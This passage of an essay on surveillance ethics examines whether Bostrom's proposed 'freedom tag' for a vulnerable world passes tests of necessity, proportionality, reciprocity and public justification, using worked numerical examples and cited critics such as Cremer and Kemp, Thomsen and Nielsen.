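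Critics sometimes miss that Bostrom's argument for mass surveillance is conditional. A reader who replied to Maxwell Tabarrok's critique, *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* (2022), objected that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if a sufficiently terrible weapon exists. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) overstate his position by calling mass surveillance his "preferred solution". They also point out that it appears in his paper's list of policy implications, where a politician in a hurry might overlook the conditions.

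### The freedom tag and the criteria

To be effective, the tag would have to be almost perfect. If there are 8,200 would-be attackers, even a system that catches 99.9% of them would miss about eight. To have an even chance of catching them all, it could miss no more than about one attacker in 12,000. If the AI also wrongly flagged one person in a million each day, officers would receive about three million false alarms a year. Even if all 8,200 attempted an attack in the same year and the system flagged every one, only one alert in 366 would be correct.

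Cremer and Kemp add that there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. This lack of evidence is only weak evidence about the tag, which would record far more than any existing programme. Their more serious point is that the people who create the most dangerous technologies often work for the armies, large companies and powerful states that control surveillance, so the watchers might overlook the most likely source of a catastrophe.

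Surveillance might also create attackers. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that totalitarianism radicalises people, so surveillance that drifts towards it could enlarge the group it is meant to stop. He names the effect after a scientist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* whose suffering in the Cultural Revolution leads her to betray humanity. A novel is not evidence of how often this happens, but the effect would not have to be common to matter, since one extra recruit per million people would double Bostrom's residual. Tabarrok also concludes that a global surveillance state could increase the risk of catastrophe.

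Whether the tag passes the necessity test depends on the goal, as it did with cab cameras. Bostrom wants a *general* ability to survive black balls, and almost by definition only a general system provides that. If the goal is to prevent engineered pandemics, there are much gentler options, and Bostrom himself recommends several. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody needed their own machine, and laboratories could check the backgrounds of their staff. Ćirković would map which technologies lead to which others, to find the black balls before anyone draws them. Cremer and Kemp would consider stopping some research, and cite the 1976 treaty against hostile weather modification, which seems to have worked. Bostrom can reply that none of these would help against a danger nobody has thought of, but it is harder to show that a particular intrusion is necessary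 when nobody can name the danger it is meant to prevent.

A milder form of universal surveillance might also be possible. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that the benefits of Bostrom's system outweigh its harms, but asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would detect catastrophic threats and leave other freedoms intact. He has not worked out how to do this, but if somebody did, the freedom tag would fail the test of least restriction.

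Balancing favours the tag if we accept the stakes. Killing 15% of humanity would mean about 1.2 billion deaths. At $14.2 million per death, the tags would repay their running costs if they cut the yearly chance of such an event by one in 15,000. If each person also lost privacy worth $960 a year, the higher of Winegar and Sunstein's two prices, the tags would need to cut it by about one in 1,900. Nobody can measure probabilities that small, and Cremer and Kemp warn that putting numbers on such guesses gives a false sense of certainty. An equally small rise in the chance of permanent tyranny could also reverse the result.

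Reciprocity matters less than usual for the intrusion, because nearly everyone would both wear a tag and gain from other people wearing theirs, but it matters a great deal for mistaken arrests. Bostrom suggests that after the destruction of a few cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,200 plotters, that would be 820,000 innocent people. Reciprocity would require the state to give them decent conditions, a quick review and a large sum of money.

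Public justification may be the hardest criterion to satisfy. Bostrom acknowledges that a government can't give its reasons if explaining a danger would teach people how to cause it. Citizens would then have to take officials' word that the threat is real. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask who defines the humanity that such measures are meant to protect, and warn that a dominant group may present its own interests as everyone's. Cremer and Kemp would put such proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens. An assembly could debate the general argument but couldn't safely hear the details of a particular weapon.

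### Do emergencies change the principles?

In an article about surveillance during the COVID-19 pandemic, Thomsen argues that an emergency raises the stakes but does not make the principles of proportionality less demanding. Governments may watch people more during a pandemic because the watching does more good, but they must weigh the good against the bad in the same way as at other times. The view he opposes, that the principles themselves relax beyond some threshold of danger, resembles the political philosopher Michael Walzer's claim that in a "supreme emergency", such as the threat of Nazi conquest, a state may intentionally harm innocent people, which is normally forbidden.

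To show what is wrong with a threshold, he supposes that surveillance must normally do at least twice as much good as harm, but only one and a half times as much once the danger reaches 100 units.

| Danger averted | Harm done by surveillance | Good per unit of harm | Verdict with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60 | 1.5 | Forbidden |
| 99 | 50 | 1.98 | Forbidden |
| 100 | 66 | About 1.5 | Permitted |

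The people in danger in the middle row could fairly complain that they go unprotected because the danger is one unit too small, even though surveillance would do more good relative to its harm in their case than in the last row.

The result also depends on how officials count dangers. Suppose one surveillance programme would prevent two disasters of 75 units each, at a ratio of 1.875. Both disasters are below the threshold, so the programme is forbidden. A pandemic made up of millions of separate infections counts as one danger of 100 units, and a programme against it passes at 1.5, though it does less good and has a worse ratio. Lowering the required ratio gradually as the danger grows could answer Thomsen's first objection but not the second, because officials could still lower the required ratio by describing several dangers as one.

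Another reason to side with Thomsen is practical. If emergencies relax the rules, officials who want more power have a reason to declare one. Cremer and Kemp cite the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the September 2001 attacks and which still underpins much of the country's surveillance. They also cite a study of natural disasters, which found that more people died where governments used more emergency powers, after accounting for the severity of the disaster.

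Thomsen denies Bostrom's supporters a special exemption for catastrophes, but his argument does not rule out the freedom tag. If the tag did more good than harm by the ordinary standard, he would have to call it proportionate.

### Do the criteria reduce to welfare?

Thomsen also notices that his standard can come close to utilitarianism. An assessor has to compare surveillance with the alternatives, and it is hard to say which alternatives to leave out. If the comparison includes every other way of doing similar good, surveillance is proportionate only when no available option is better. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, require the same thing.

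The reduction argument leads to a similar conclusion by including the harms of resentment, lost trust and misuse in total welfare. Fairness, openness and restraint then all raise welfare, and the criteria become rules of thumb for a total that is too difficult to calculate.

These harms are real, though hard to measure. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes research in which people changed their behaviour because they believed surveillance was everywhere, whether or not anyone was watching. On misuse, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) quotes the political scientist Steven Feldstein, who finds that even democracies with strong oversight frequently fail to protect rights in their surveillance programmes.

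Including these costs largely removes the disagreement about the intrusive metro system. Its advantage was only $4.20 per passenger, and the risk that someone will misuse a year of stored journeys could easily outweigh that. If the system were still better after all costs and benefits had been counted accurately, it would be hard to say what was wrong with it.

The useless cameras also do badly when the welfare calculation includes more of their effects. Suppose there is a one in five chance each year that passengers learn the cameras are useless, and that the resulting loss of trust would cost $50 million. The expected loss is $10 million, more than the system's net benefit of $8 million. Passengers who wrongly feel safe may also take more risks, and the $9 million of running costs could pay for something that works. The criteria and total welfare still disagree only if the operator can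 keep the secret indefinitely, and that disagreement is about whether a harmless lie is wrong.

The criteria and total welfare can still disagree about the minority case after we count resentment. Suppose resentment raises the cost of each search from $100 to $250 when guards search only one group. Random mistakes are then better for total welfare, which agrees with the criteria. But if the cameras that misread the minority made only 4,000 mistakes a year instead of 10,000, the total cost would again be the same as with random mistakes, and all of the mistakes would still fall on the minority. Anyone who objected to the unfairness itself, and not just to the resentment, would still have an objection, though a weaker one because guards would search 6,000 fewer innocent people.

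The case of withheld compensation remains the clearest disagreement between the criteria and total welfare, because it already excludes resentment, lost trust and changes in behaviour, which leaves no indirect harms to add. A utilitarian can reply that our intuitions come from a world where people do find out, and may be unreliable about one where they never do. That doubt is reasonable for such an unusual case, but it applies just as much to the hiker, and few people would conclude that the hiker owes nothing if the cabin's owner never notices the missing chairs.

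### When the operator supplies the estimates

Even someone convinced by the reduction argument might keep the criteria, because the welfare sum often relies on figures from the organisation that wants to install the system. Suppose operators propose 100 systems, of which 20 would each add 10 units of welfare and 80 would each remove 5. If the operators' estimates make every proposal look beneficial, a regulator who relies on the sums approves them all, for a net loss of 200 units. Fixed criteria, with the burden of proof on the operator, might reject half of the beneficial systems but nine-tenths of the harmful ones, for a net gain of 60 units.

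| Value of each good system | Approve by operators' sums | Approve by fixed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −200 | +60 |
| 100 | +1,600 | +960 |

In the first row, the criteria produce more total welfare, although they reject ten systems that would have helped. A regulator with its own accurate figures would approve only the helpful systems, for an even higher total of 200. This is more an argument against biased estimates than against adding up welfare. It also assumes that operators find criteria harder to manipulate than sums, which is true only if someone independent checks the evidence.

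The second row shows the argument's weakness. When each good system is worth 100, wrongly rejecting ten of them loses more welfare than the criteria save by stopping all the bad ones. With these numbers, approving everything becomes the better policy once a good system is worth more than 36. Upshur faced this problem during SARS, when waiting for proof that quarantine worked could have killed people. Bostrom thinks the whole world could face it if instructions for an easily made weapon suddenly appeared online. A burden of proof would then protect people's privacy but delay monitoring until somebody had used the weapon.

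One way to limit the harm from delay is to demand less proof for measures that are easy to undo. A health officer who orders a ten-day quarantine on weak evidence can release everyone if it turns out to be pointless. The freedom tag would be much harder to undo. Bostrom suggests building the system in advance, using little of its power, and requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone could use more. But he accepts that even a system on standby, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", makes oppression more likely. In *Informing research priorities for distributed acoustic sensing* (2026), some members of a citizens' panel on cables that sense vibrations also feared that the technology would be much harder to control once it was embedded, though others thought it added little to existing surveillance.

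Bostrom replies that a careful system built in calm times might pre-empt a worse one built in a panic. That possibility would be a good reason to design the safeguards now. It is a weaker reason to put the tags on people, because a government that panicked later could remove the safeguards from a system that was already running.
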